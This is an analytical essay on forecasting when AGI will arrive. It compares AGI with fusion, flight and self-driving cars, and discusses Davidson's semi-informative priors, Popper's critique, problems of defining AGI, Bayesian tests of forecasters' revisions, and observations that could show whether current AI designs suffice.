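Fusion's most famous missed date comes from the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976), which projected a working demonstration reactor between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and progress, with 1998 as the reference case. The agency estimated that year that developing fusion through to the demonstration reactor would cost about $15 billion in 1978 dollars. The planners expected no reactor under a budget that maintained existing laboratories but built nothing new, a funding level people now call "fusion never". According to Astral Codex Ten, actual US funding has been below even that level.

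In 1990 dollars, the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion by 1990, out of a total of $36 billion implied by the 1976 plan. Planners had by then reduced the total to $29 billion by relying more on other countries, which left $18 billion to spend. They asked for about $600 million a year and set a target date of 2020. At that rate $18 billion would last 30 years, so in this case "30 years away" was the remaining cost divided by the requested budget, and half the budget would have made the estimate 60 years. In 1996, after further cuts, the government gave up its target date, by then about 2025, and turned the program toward basic science.

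Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, attributes fusion's delays mainly to a lack of funding. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, he writes that funding rose with the oil price in the 1970s and collapsed in the late 1980s, after which the program stagnated for 20 years. He stands to benefit from larger budgets, but the spending figures support his account.

They don't show that the money would have produced a reactor in 1998. ITER is the best evidence on that question, because governments representing more than half of the world's population have paid for it. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the estimated cost rose from €5 billion in 2001 to €15 billion in 2010. The date for the first plasma moved from 2016 to 2019, then 2020, then 2025, and operation is now planned to start in 2034.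 The causes included the pandemic, cracks in cooling pipes and a halt ordered by the French nuclear regulator.

The latest delay is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 plasma would have been only a brief, "rather symbolic" test of an incomplete machine, and the experiments with deuterium and tritium slipped only from 2035 to 2039. Politics also caused delay, as the partners spent 18 months unable to agree on a site. Even so, a threefold rise in cost suggests that the planners of 1976, who knew much less about large tokamaks, had also set their figure too low.

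Underfunding explains why nobody built the next machine in the 1990s. Much of what happened once people tried was because they had underestimated the engineering. The 1976 plan also assumed solutions to problems that are still unsolved. In World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026), companies name three long-term challenges, none of which the triple product measures: materials that can withstand the neutrons, efficient use of power, and making enough tritium on site.

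### What carries over to AGI

The joke about fusion does not apply to AGI. Fusion's dates slipped partly because forecasters assumed budgets that never came, whereas AI companies have had more money than almost anyone predicted. Private fusion companies have raised $14.24 billion in the six years that their trade association has kept count. Spending on AI chips and data centers is nearly $1 trillion a year, which exceeds that total in less than a week.

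AI also earns money before it reaches the goal. A tokamak at 79% of the level needed for Q = 1 generates no electricity to sell, but a model that can do a fraction of a programmer's work already has customers, and their payments help fund the next model. This income makes a 30-year pause for lack of money much less likely, though investors could still lose patience.

Fusion and AI also differ in how quickly engineers can learn from tests. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls that engineers used to tell the same 30-year joke about electric rocket engines, which now propel hundreds of spacecraft. Frequent, quick tests helped those engineers, but fusion experiments may be too large and expensive for that. AI is closer to the rocket engines, since companies release several models a year. Data centers and chip factories take longer to build, but companies have built many of them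 before, whereas ITER is one of a kind.

Three inferences survive these differences:

1. **A steady exponential can stop just short of its goal.** The triple product doubled about 15 times before it stalled. METR's time horizon has a shorter history, and it too depends on inputs that cannot keep growing at the present rate far beyond 2030.
2. **Reaching a threshold is different from having a product.** Four years after the first shot with Q above 1, nobody sells fusion power. An AI could similarly pass a test for AGI while reliability, cost or missing skills still keep it out of most jobs.
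3. **Uncertainty about AGI should be wider than it was for fusion.** Fusion researchers could say in 1995 that they were at 79% of a known level, and they were still decades out. Nobody can state a comparable percentage for AGI, since there is no agreed threshold.

The third point is a reason to spread probability toward both earlier and later dates, though people often take it as a reason to expect AGI late. If nobody knows how much work is left, there may also be less than most people think.

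In the terms used for AGI, tokamaks since the 1970s have been close to a feasible route that lacked its inputs, because physicists knew they needed a larger machine or stronger magnets. The main doubt about AGI is whether current designs lack a necessary method, such as one for learning on the job. The history of fusion offers little evidence about how long it takes to find a missing method, and earlier inventions are a better guide.

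### Wright in 1901 and Fermi in 1939

In the summer of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright's new glider produced much less lift than the published tables predicted. Wilbur later recalled telling his brother that people would not fly for 50 years. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel, tested about 200 wing shapes and found that the standard figures were wrong. They flew a powered airplane in December 1903.

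Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, said in early 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When a colleague asked what he meant by remote, he said about 10%. Within months, experiments showed that each splitting nucleus releases about two neutrons, enough in principle to keep a reaction going. Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942.

Fermi may not have been mistaken, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Both stories are also famous because success followed, while nobody collects examples of experts who said "50 years" and were right. Two such anecdotes can't show that experts are usually too pessimistic, but they do show that even people about to succeed may not expect it.

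A cheap measurement changed the outlook in each case by removing the main uncertainty. No such measurement could have replaced the large tokamak. If AGI mostly needs more computing power, outsiders should be able to follow progress toward it, as they can follow the construction of SPARC. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, a forecast of 50 years could be accurate, or two researchers could find the idea and make the forecast obsolete within two years.

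### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a mixed case. In 2004 the US military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one drove seven. A year later, five finished a similar course. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, which did not happen. But Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities.

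A 2015 prediction that cars would drive themselves by 2020 came true in parts of Phoenix but almost nowhere else. People could end up arguing over AGI forecasts in the same way, with both sides claiming to have been right.

The delay in self-driving cars came largely from rare mistakes. American drivers travel about 80 million miles for each road death. A prototype that makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles will usually give a flawless demonstration. If one in 100 of those mistakes would kill somebody, the car has to become 800 times as reliable to match human drivers. That takes nearly ten doublings in reliability, and a passenger on a short ride could not notice any of them. More mistakes are acceptable in much office work than in driving, so AI may spread faster in offices, but impressive demonstrations are a poor guide to when it will be reliable enough to work alone.

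### Choosing a reference class

Comparing AGI with other projects is an informal version of reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds out how long similar past projects took and starts from that before considering the details of her own case. This protects her from the optimism of people who know only their own plan. The method works well for railways and bridges because there are hundreds of past examples.

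A forecast of AGI based on past projects depends almost entirely on which projects count as similar. The nuclear chain reaction took nine years from Leo Szilard's idea in 1933. Driverless taxis took 16 years from the first desert race for autonomous cars. Powered flight took 104 years from George Cayley's 1799 design for an airplane with fixed wings, and fusion power remains unfinished after more than 70 years. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, AGI would be 61 years overdue if it took as long as the chain reaction and would arrive in 2060 if it took as long as flight. Including abandoned projects, which this list omits, would make the typical wait longer.

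### Davidson's 2021 method

Tom Davidson tried to make this kind of reasoning systematic in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). His method deliberately ignores almost everything about AI except how long people have tried to build AGI and how hard such goals tend to be. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, it treats each calendar year as a trial with the same, unknown chance of success, so each year without AGI is slight evidence that the chance is low.

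Suppose that, before the first trial in 1957, the forecaster gives AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving that year. It is as if she had already seen 300 trials, one of them successful. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is:

1 / (300 + n)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of failing again was 363/364, then 364/365 for the following year, and so on. Over the 16 years to 2036, the chance of failing every time is:

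363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379, or 95.8%

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving only the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 4%.

The result depends heavily on the first guess. Starting at 1 in 100 gives 9%, and starting at 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. It also depends on what counts as a trial. If the 16 years to 2036 contain as much research effort as the previous 64, it may be fairer to count them as 64 trials, which raises the chance from 4% to 15%. Davidson considered measuring trials by researchers' working time and by compute, as well as by calendar years. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave between 1% and 18%.

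One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum version of Epoch AI's guide, called the approach "useless" because there is no clear first trial whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. This is a fair criticism of the 1-in-300 figure, but a forecaster who refuses to choose a starting point usually has one anyway, and writing it down lets others dispute it.

A bigger limitation is that the method treats a year of great progress the same as a year with none. From 2021 to 2026, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. The calendar version counts this as six more failures and lowers the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. It would also give fusion about the same chance as AGI, since both efforts began in the 1950s, even though one fusion company has nearly finished a machine that should pass Q = 1.

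The 4% is therefore only a starting point, which a forecaster should adjust for evidence about AI itself. If she thinks that recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, her 4% becomes about 29%. That factor of ten is hard to choose, since a fusion forecaster in 1995 could have chosen an even larger one based on 26 years of doublings.

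## The case that timelines cannot be forecast

Some critics doubt that any method can predict when AGI will arrive much better than Davidson's does. Some of their arguments apply to any invention and others only to AGI.

### Predicting knowledge nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper made the most general argument in 1957, against Marxists and others who claimed to know the laws of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reasoning that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

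If AGI needs a method of learning on the job that nobody has found, a forecaster must know how hard the method is to find before she can say when researchers will find it. She can hardly judge that difficulty without knowing what the method is. The forum post *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce...* similarly expects AGI to come from combining significant ideas about intelligence, which depend on a few exceptional thinkers and often on one another.

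The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper also warned against treating trends as laws, because a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither.

Part of Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has now, then nobody has it now, but that doesn't prove that the future will bring important surprises. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, which doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Experience suggests that the future will bring important surprises, so this objection weakens Popper's claim to a logical proof but doesn't help forecasters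 much.

People can also foresee an invention in outline. Some predicted television before anyone knew how to build it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. His calculation showed that spaceflight was possible, but it didn't show when a rocket would first reach space, which happened in 1944.

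The best reply on dates is that discoveries can come at a regular rate even when no single discovery is predictable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies. They assumed that each cost falls by some average percentage a year, with random variation, and compared forecasts made from past data with later costs. The errors followed the same pattern across many technologies and forecast lengths, so the method can indicate how wrong a new forecast is likely to be, even if no one knows what engineers will invent.

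In a simple version of this model, where each year's variation is independent, the typical error after T years is:

s × √(T + T²/m)

Here s is the typical yearly variation and m is the number of years of past data. The first term in the square root comes from luck in future years, and the second from error in the estimated trend. Suppose a technology improves by one doubling a year, with a typical variation of half a doubling, and the forecaster has ten years of data. Her typical error is about 0.8 doublings after two years and 3.9 after 20. If her goal is 20 doublings away, she can expect to reach it in 20 years, give or take about four.

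AGI forecasters would welcome a range that narrow, but it assumes that the trend continues and that the forecaster knows how far away the goal is. All 53 technologies also had prices, so they had already been invented. Their costs are good evidence of how quickly known technologies improve but poor evidence of when something will first be invented.

Regular rates of discovery could still help forecast AGI if it needs many missing ideas. Suppose it needs one idea, with a constant chance of discovery and an average wait of ten years. The middle 90% of possible waits runs from six months to 30 years. If it needs ten ideas, one after another, with an average wait of one year each, the average total is still ten years. But the middle 90% runs only from about five to 16 years, because early and late discoveries partly cancel out.

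Popper's argument is therefore strongest against dates for a distant route that lacks one big idea, and much weaker against dates for a feasible route. He accepted conditional predictions, such as how an economy will behave under certain conditions. A forecast of what AI will do if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year has the same form.

### No settled forecasts to check

When a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. AGI has never arrived, so nobody can check an AGI forecaster's probabilities this way. Sarma and colleagues add that skill at short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. There is also no evidence about whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject or superforecasters' skill at forecasting matters more for AGI.

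A partial answer is to test forecasters on intermediate steps. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* did this by comparing researchers' predictions with outcomes for tasks such as folding laundry. Eliezer Yudkowsky once tried this kind of test at a conference where most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the *least* impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years.

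After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could put away the contents of a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI scored 50% to 60% on these at the time, and the panelist was confident that it would not reach 80% to 90%. A few months later, AI improved unexpectedly but still scored below 80%.

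Yudkowsky argued that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should easily be able to name some things that will be impossible in two. People who expect AGI soon should also be able to make short-range predictions, since their dates imply rapid progress in the next year. Testing such predictions can reveal a bad forecasting model, but it can't show that a good one is right about the last steps to AGI if those steps need abilities that none of the predictions cover.

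### No clear moment of arrival

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to ask when AGI will arrive. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the first test could see that the bomb had worked, and its use changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have neither an obvious moment of success nor such an immediate effect.

They divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

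- **Effects on the world.** OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, depends partly on what people allow AI to do. An AI can't outperform a medical researcher if nobody lets it run trials on patients, however capable it is. A laboratory can't test for this in advance.
- **Internal workings.** Some researchers want a system that understands and reasons as people do. It is hard to observe this directly, and AI can pass behavioral tests such as Turing's without having it.
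- **Test scores.** These are easy to measure, but developers can raise them without making the system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could meaningfully call a system AGI only after seeing its effects. Observers had just disagreed widely about OpenAI's o3 model, which the economist Tyler Cowen called AGI and others saw as only a small improvement.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, argues in Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) that AI's abilities are so uneven that it could be dangerous in some respects while still weak in others, so the arrival of AGI may not be the moment that matters. Even companies with billions of dollars at stake have stopped relying on the term. *Why there is no AGI* reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI, which would have ended some of Microsoft's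 rights. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032.

The usual answer is to forecast something more precise. Middle age has no exact beginning, but a demographer can still predict when half of a country's population will be over 40. The Forecasting Research Institute's test and the Superhuman AI Researcher are attempts at this kind of precision, although people could still argue over whether a particular system had met them. Sarma and colleagues also point out that some definitions of AGI remain coherent even though AI's abilities are uneven. If AGI must do *all* tasks as well as an expert, an AI that falls short on some isn't AGI yet. It is still hard to judge how far away AGI is, because a system that beats people in 80% of fields could be close to it or very far from it.

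Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust any AGI date that comes without a test for AGI, but it does not rule out dates for specific events. They call for early warning of AI that can improve itself, a capability they say definitions of AGI don't capture. The latest forecasts from the AI Futures Project concern an event of that kind.

A related problem is that, for some goals, people learn what is required only as they get closer. *The AI Progress Paradox* counts AGI among these goals, along with self-driving cars and curing cancer. Suppose a forecaster lists ten abilities that AI needs, and every two solved reveal one more. The full list would have about 20 abilities, so a date based on the first ten would be far too early. She could correct for this if new requirements appeared at a known, steady rate, but nobody has measured that rate for AGI.

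### Forecasts that change the date

A forecast of AGI, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can affect when the event happens. Sarma and colleagues explain that an early date can bring AGI closer by attracting money and talented people, or delay it by frightening governments into slowing development. A late date can discourage investors. If the date depends on the forecast, it may seem that no published forecast can be right.

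A published forecast can change when AGI arrives and still be correct, provided people don't react too strongly. Suppose that if forecasters publish a date of 2040, investors respond and AGI arrives in 2036, and that each year they move the forecast earlier brings AGI forward by another six months. Publishing 2036 would then lead to AGI in 2034, and publishing 2034 would lead to AGI in 2033, but a forecast of 2032 would be correct. If each year's change in the forecast instead moved AGI by a full year, AGI would always arrive four years before the published date, and no published forecast could be correct.

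Expectations can make technology more predictable. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and the industry used his trend to plan its research and investment. He later called the trend "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

Political reactions are harder to include. The AI Futures Project makes its 2027 forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. That is a sensible way to separate technical questions from political ones, but a planner also needs to know how likely a slowdown is. A widely read forecast of AGI in 2027 could make a slowdown more likely.

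### Fire alarms and the history of technology

Yudkowsky's best-known essay on the subject, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), starts with a 1968 experiment in which students completed a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since smoke under a door is often better evidence of a fire than the alarm is.

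He argued that no sign will convince everyone AGI is near before it exists. He also argued that people can rarely predict the timing of a major invention with confidence more than a year or two ahead, especially if they are outside the leading project. He cited Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi as insiders who misjudged their own inventions.

The first claim has been right so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists earlier candidates for an alarm, including mastering chess and Go and passing the Turing test. AI did all of these without most people concluding that AGI was near. Another candidate was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI reached that standard in 2025. In autumn 2026, AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but experts still disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive.

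Yudkowsky also imagined critics saying, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI was writing computer science papers. AI can now write them, and critics instead cite messy office work and choosing research questions as things it still can't do. This fits his prediction that people would always find something missing, but it doesn't show that AGI is near, because the critics may be right about what is missing. He also said that each breakthrough would leave people unsure how many more they needed.

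Yudkowsky was less accurate about what people would be willing to say. He expected heads of major research groups to go on dismissing concern about AGI until the end, and thought it would take blatant signs before others dared to suggest it was even 10 or 15 years away. Instead, company leaders have given some of the earliest dates for its arrival. In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, one reader objected that AI had had the "exact opposite problem", because people had been calling it ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Yudkowsky's examples leave out these false alarms, so they can't show whether forecasts are more often too early or too late.

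Ben Landau-Taylor's *Against AGI timelines* makes a more sweeping argument, which he summarizes as "The history of technology development shows that you can’t time things like this." He considers the arguments for late dates as weak as those for early ones. One of his examples is spaceflight, whose pioneers correctly foresaw some machines but also designed many that nobody has built.

The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 give him considerable support. Kokotajlo moved his date later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and researchers' forecast for a famous mathematics problem was about 28 years too late. But advances that company leaders expected within six months usually took no more than 18. People can evidently predict the timing of some steps in AI to within a factor of three, at least when the work is already under way. Neither result settles whether anyone can predict when AGI will arrive.

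Readers of the essay made two good replies. One was that spaceflight slowed down because there was little money to be made from it in the near term, which is probably not true of AGI. The other was that there is no default timeline. If a government makes no preparations because nobody can predict AGI, it is acting as if AGI were unlikely to come soon, and that also needs a justification. Landau-Taylor's evidence is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates rather than to make no forecast.

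### Two tests of a forecaster's revisions

Even before AGI arrives, we can check whether a forecaster revises her estimates sensibly, because her revisions should not drift in a direction she could have predicted. Suppose she gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. She thinks next year's news is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good news would raise her estimate to 60%. Bad news must then lower it to 20%, so that the average is still 40%. If she expects her estimate to average 50% next year, she should say 50% now.

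AGI forecasts seem to have failed this test between 2022 and early 2025, when most of the predicted dates moved earlier. Each year without AGI should by itself have pushed the dates slightly later, so either progress exceeded forecasters' expectations year after year or forecasters were reacting too slowly.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, even apart from the reversal in 2025. If five independent revisions are each equally likely to move a forecast earlier or later, all five will move in the same direction one time in 16. Agreement is even more likely when forecasters react to the same news, and some, like Cotra, had also adopted a less demanding definition of what they were forecasting.

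The second test is whether predicted dates keep receding, which can happen even when the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose AGI has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 23 years. A forecaster who knew this would give a median of 2049 in 2026, and 2059 in 2036 if AGI still hadn't arrived. Her median would stay 23 years away for as long as AGI hadn't arrived, and there is a 22% chance that this would go on for 50 years.

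This is consistent with the rule against predictable drift, which applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, not to the median. In 2026 she gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2050. There is a 26% chance that AGI will have arrived by 2036, which would raise her estimate to 100%, and a 74% chance that it won't have, which would lower it to 35%. The weighted average is still 52% because the rise, though less likely, would be larger than the fall.

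A receding date is more suspicious when researchers already know the remaining steps. If a company says a reactor needs ten years of construction and says the same five years later, something has gone wrong. But when one idea is missing, research can go on for years without shortening the expected wait. A long wait is still some evidence that the yearly chance of success is lower than people thought. Someone who initially considered 3% and 0.5% equally likely should, after 50 years without success, give the 3% figure only a 22% chance of being right.

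### What forecasters can still predict

Sarma and colleagues rated the signals people use to judge when AGI will arrive. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date.

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | More compute may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | Investors can be wrong |
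| General shift toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and participants may be biased |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium | They could break if methods change |
| Specific AGI dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move them a lot |
| Economic effects | Low | Experts disagree about how fast AI will spread |

The third rating is probably too generous, because the surveys, markets and models influence one another. The high ratings for compute and investment are easier to defend, at least for the next few years. Data centers take so long to build that companies must already have started or planned much of what they will use in 2028. A financial crash could still interrupt construction, but outsiders can see the building and spending before the AI models exist.

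Forecasters can also project measured skills a short way ahead without knowing which trend is right. METR's time horizon will grow about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. The two forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year, about 30 after three years and about 75,000 after ten. Even the one-year difference matters to a company deciding what work to give AI, and recent short-range forecasts have often been too low. But forecasters can see such errors within a year or so and correct the trend. An AGI date also depends on what level of skill is enough and whether any ability is missing, and a forecaster may learn nothing about either from another year of accurate predictions.

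## Observations that would tell a feasible route from a distant one

Some forecasters think current designs can reach AGI, and others think these designs lack a necessary method. Most people on both sides expect test scores to rise, so another year of rising scores may bring them no closer to agreement. Unlike fusion researchers, who had an agreed measure of their distance from the goal, AGI forecasters have to look for results that are more likely if one side is right than if the other is.

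### How much a result should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that current designs suffice and that a method is missing. She gives a particular result an 80% chance of appearing within a year if current designs suffice and a 40% chance if they don't. In 200 imaginary worlds, 100 of each kind, the result appears in 80 of the first kind and 40 of the second. If she sees the result, her probability that current designs suffice should rise from 50% to 67% (80 of 120 worlds). If the year passes without it, her probability should fall to 25% (20 of 80 worlds).

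A new benchmark record is much less informative. If she thinks a record within a year is 98% likely when current designs suffice and 95% likely when they don't, seeing one raises her estimate that current designs suffice from 50% to 50.8%. A year without a record would lower that estimate to 29%, but she thinks there is only a 3.5% chance of that.

A useful observation also needs a reasonable chance of going either way. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, therefore judge a question by its "value of information", the amount by which its answer should reduce uncertainty on average. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

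H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is one bit at a probability of 50% and zero at certainty. A question's value of information is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. In the first example, the forecaster has a 60% chance of moving to 67% (entropy 0.92) and a 40% chance of moving to 25% (entropy 0.81). The average is 0.88, so the question is worth about 0.12 bits.

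The question about a benchmark record is worth only 0.005 bits. A question about a spectacular result is worth the same if the result has a 1% chance when current designs suffice and a 0.01% chance when they don't. Seeing the result would raise her estimate to 99%, but she almost certainly won't see it, and its absence would barely change her estimate.

Choosing questions whose answers will shift a forecast is hard, at least for AI. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose intermediate questions for 293 forecasts on the prediction market Polymarket, then measured how far the market's probability moved when each question's answer became known. The best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline with random timing.

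### Asking people what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 24 people, mostly experts on AI and its risks. Each person estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that would change that estimate considerably and, for each one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. The events and estimates form a "conditional tree". The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions, and eight skilled forecasters rated how informative the questions were.

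Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Even so, learning the answer to the best question in the comparison would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. For a popular question about when machines will match human intelligence, the figure is 0.14%. These figures rest on quick guesses from eight people, which are a weak basis for exact numbers. Researchers could use the same interviews to ask instead about the chance of reaching AGI by 2035 with current designs.

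The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel came close to this in spring 2026 by asking its members which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the published highlights leave out their answers.

A smaller study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), did ask how particular results would change people's forecasts. Its eight experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and its ten superforecasters gave a median of 8%. Both groups thought record scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, would give them little information, because many already expected such scores by 2027.

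When given a scenario in which AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median probability of the acceleration to 18%, while the experts' median hardly moved, at 20.5%. The superforecasters' change implies that they thought this result was about two and a half times as likely if the acceleration was coming as if it wasn't. This one observation could therefore settle most of the groups' disagreement about the pace of progress.

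The experts and superforecasters would still disagree about the consequences. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a year, was over 18%, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. The gap did not close even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration.

### RAND's three disputes and two triggers

Sarma and colleagues divide the argument over AGI into three disputes and propose evidence that would help settle each one:

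- **Capability.** Will scaling current designs be enough? The best evidence would come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Both sides expect these runs to raise benchmark scores, so the test is whether models also improve at unfamiliar tasks, at reasoning about causes and at long problems with many steps.
- **Diffusion.** How fast will AGI change the economy? Gradual evidence may never settle this, because weak productivity figures fit both slow adoption and the early stage of a fast one.
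- **Takeoff.** How quickly will AI improve once it matches people at important mental work? The share of AI research that AI has automated would be the most direct evidence.

As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, the capability test is hard to apply because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a model has generalized or has only combined examples close to the new task.

They also suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind long timelines if AI either completes multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

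The software trigger has arguably been met already. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four reliably. By early 2026, agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take people weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a time horizon of years or decades at 50% reliability but only hours or days at 90%. A planner who doesn't specify the reliability and the kind of project could accurately report either that AI has met this trigger or that it is far from doing so.

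Performance on long software projects is also weaker evidence of whether a route is feasible than it once was, because even a critic such as Yann LeCun now exempts programming from his criticism.

Whether the research trigger has been met depends on what a planner counts. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI writes most of the code, but people still steer most of the changes. Sarma and colleagues warn that research isn't necessarily speeding up just because a larger share of the work is automated. Results per unit of time and compute would be a better trigger than the share of work automated.

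### Wiblin's four unresolved questions

In July 2026 Wiblin listed four unanswered questions that he thinks explain why some people in the industry expect superintelligence around 2028 and others in 15 to 25 years:

1. **How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?** It may have to match the very best researchers, or it may be enough to think quickly, run many copies and be adequate at parts of the job.
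2. **Do current models lack a crucial ability that is hard to train?** His candidates are learning from few examples, coping with very unfamiliar situations and having original insights.
3. **How far does training on checkable tasks improve other work?** If the benefits spread widely, more reinforcement learning on code could produce a good manager. If they don't, AI could become a superhuman programmer and remain mediocre at running a small business.
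4. **How much would automating AI research speed it up?** If experiments are limited by compute, replacing every researcher with AI might only double the pace. It might also multiply it by ten or twenty.

The questions about missing abilities and checkable tasks are the most relevant to judging whether a route is feasible. An AI company could investigate the question about checkable tasks by training two copies of a model, giving one far more practice on code and mathematics, and comparing them on tasks such as planning and negotiation. Wiblin suspects that companies know more about this from their own experiments than they have published.

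He also says he would be more impressed by an AI having a sudden, deep insight than by its finding a proof through patient elimination, because developers don't directly train models to have such insights. In other tests too, an ability that appears without special training is better evidence of general intelligence than one that a company spent a year training for.

### Holding compute fixed

Past data have not settled the question about compute limits. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace compute. They got conflicting estimates from two versions of their economic model.

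In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI suggest ways to collect better evidence, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. A related experiment could give two teams the same compute but give one of them ten times as many AI agents. If discoveries depend equally on labor and compute, as in Cotra's model, the larger team should make them about 3.2 times as fast. If experiments impose a hard limit, the larger team would be barely any faster.

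The results may be disappointing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most improvements in software may come from better training data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few techniques that work best at large scale. An AI restricted to small experiments might struggle to find such techniques.

Outsiders can watch a small version of this test in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. In April 2026, METR sorted the contributions into those made by people and those by AI agents. If agents made a growing share of the large improvements, that would be evidence that AI can advance research without more compute, though only at a scale far below that of a leading model.

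### Seven observations to watch

The thresholds in this table are illustrative, and people on each side could reasonably choose others.

| Observation | If current designs suffice | If a method is missing | Status in December 2026 | Would count against current designs | Would count against a missing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Agents improve for months through notes or further training | Improvement stops after days or weeks | Notes help in short games; no clear progress over months | In 2029, agents are no better after six months than after a week | An agent improves as much in six months as a new employee |
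| Unfamiliar tasks without special training | Models do well on new kinds of test at launch | Scores start near zero and rise only after training for the test | ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months | Leading models fail several more new tests at launch | A model matches people on several tests written after its release |
| Untidy work lasting weeks | The gap with tidy tasks stays constant or shrinks | The gap grows | No model has met Epoch AI's standard for its staff | Benchmark time horizons grow tenfold, but employers accept no more of AI's work | AI-run shops compete profitably with shops run by people |
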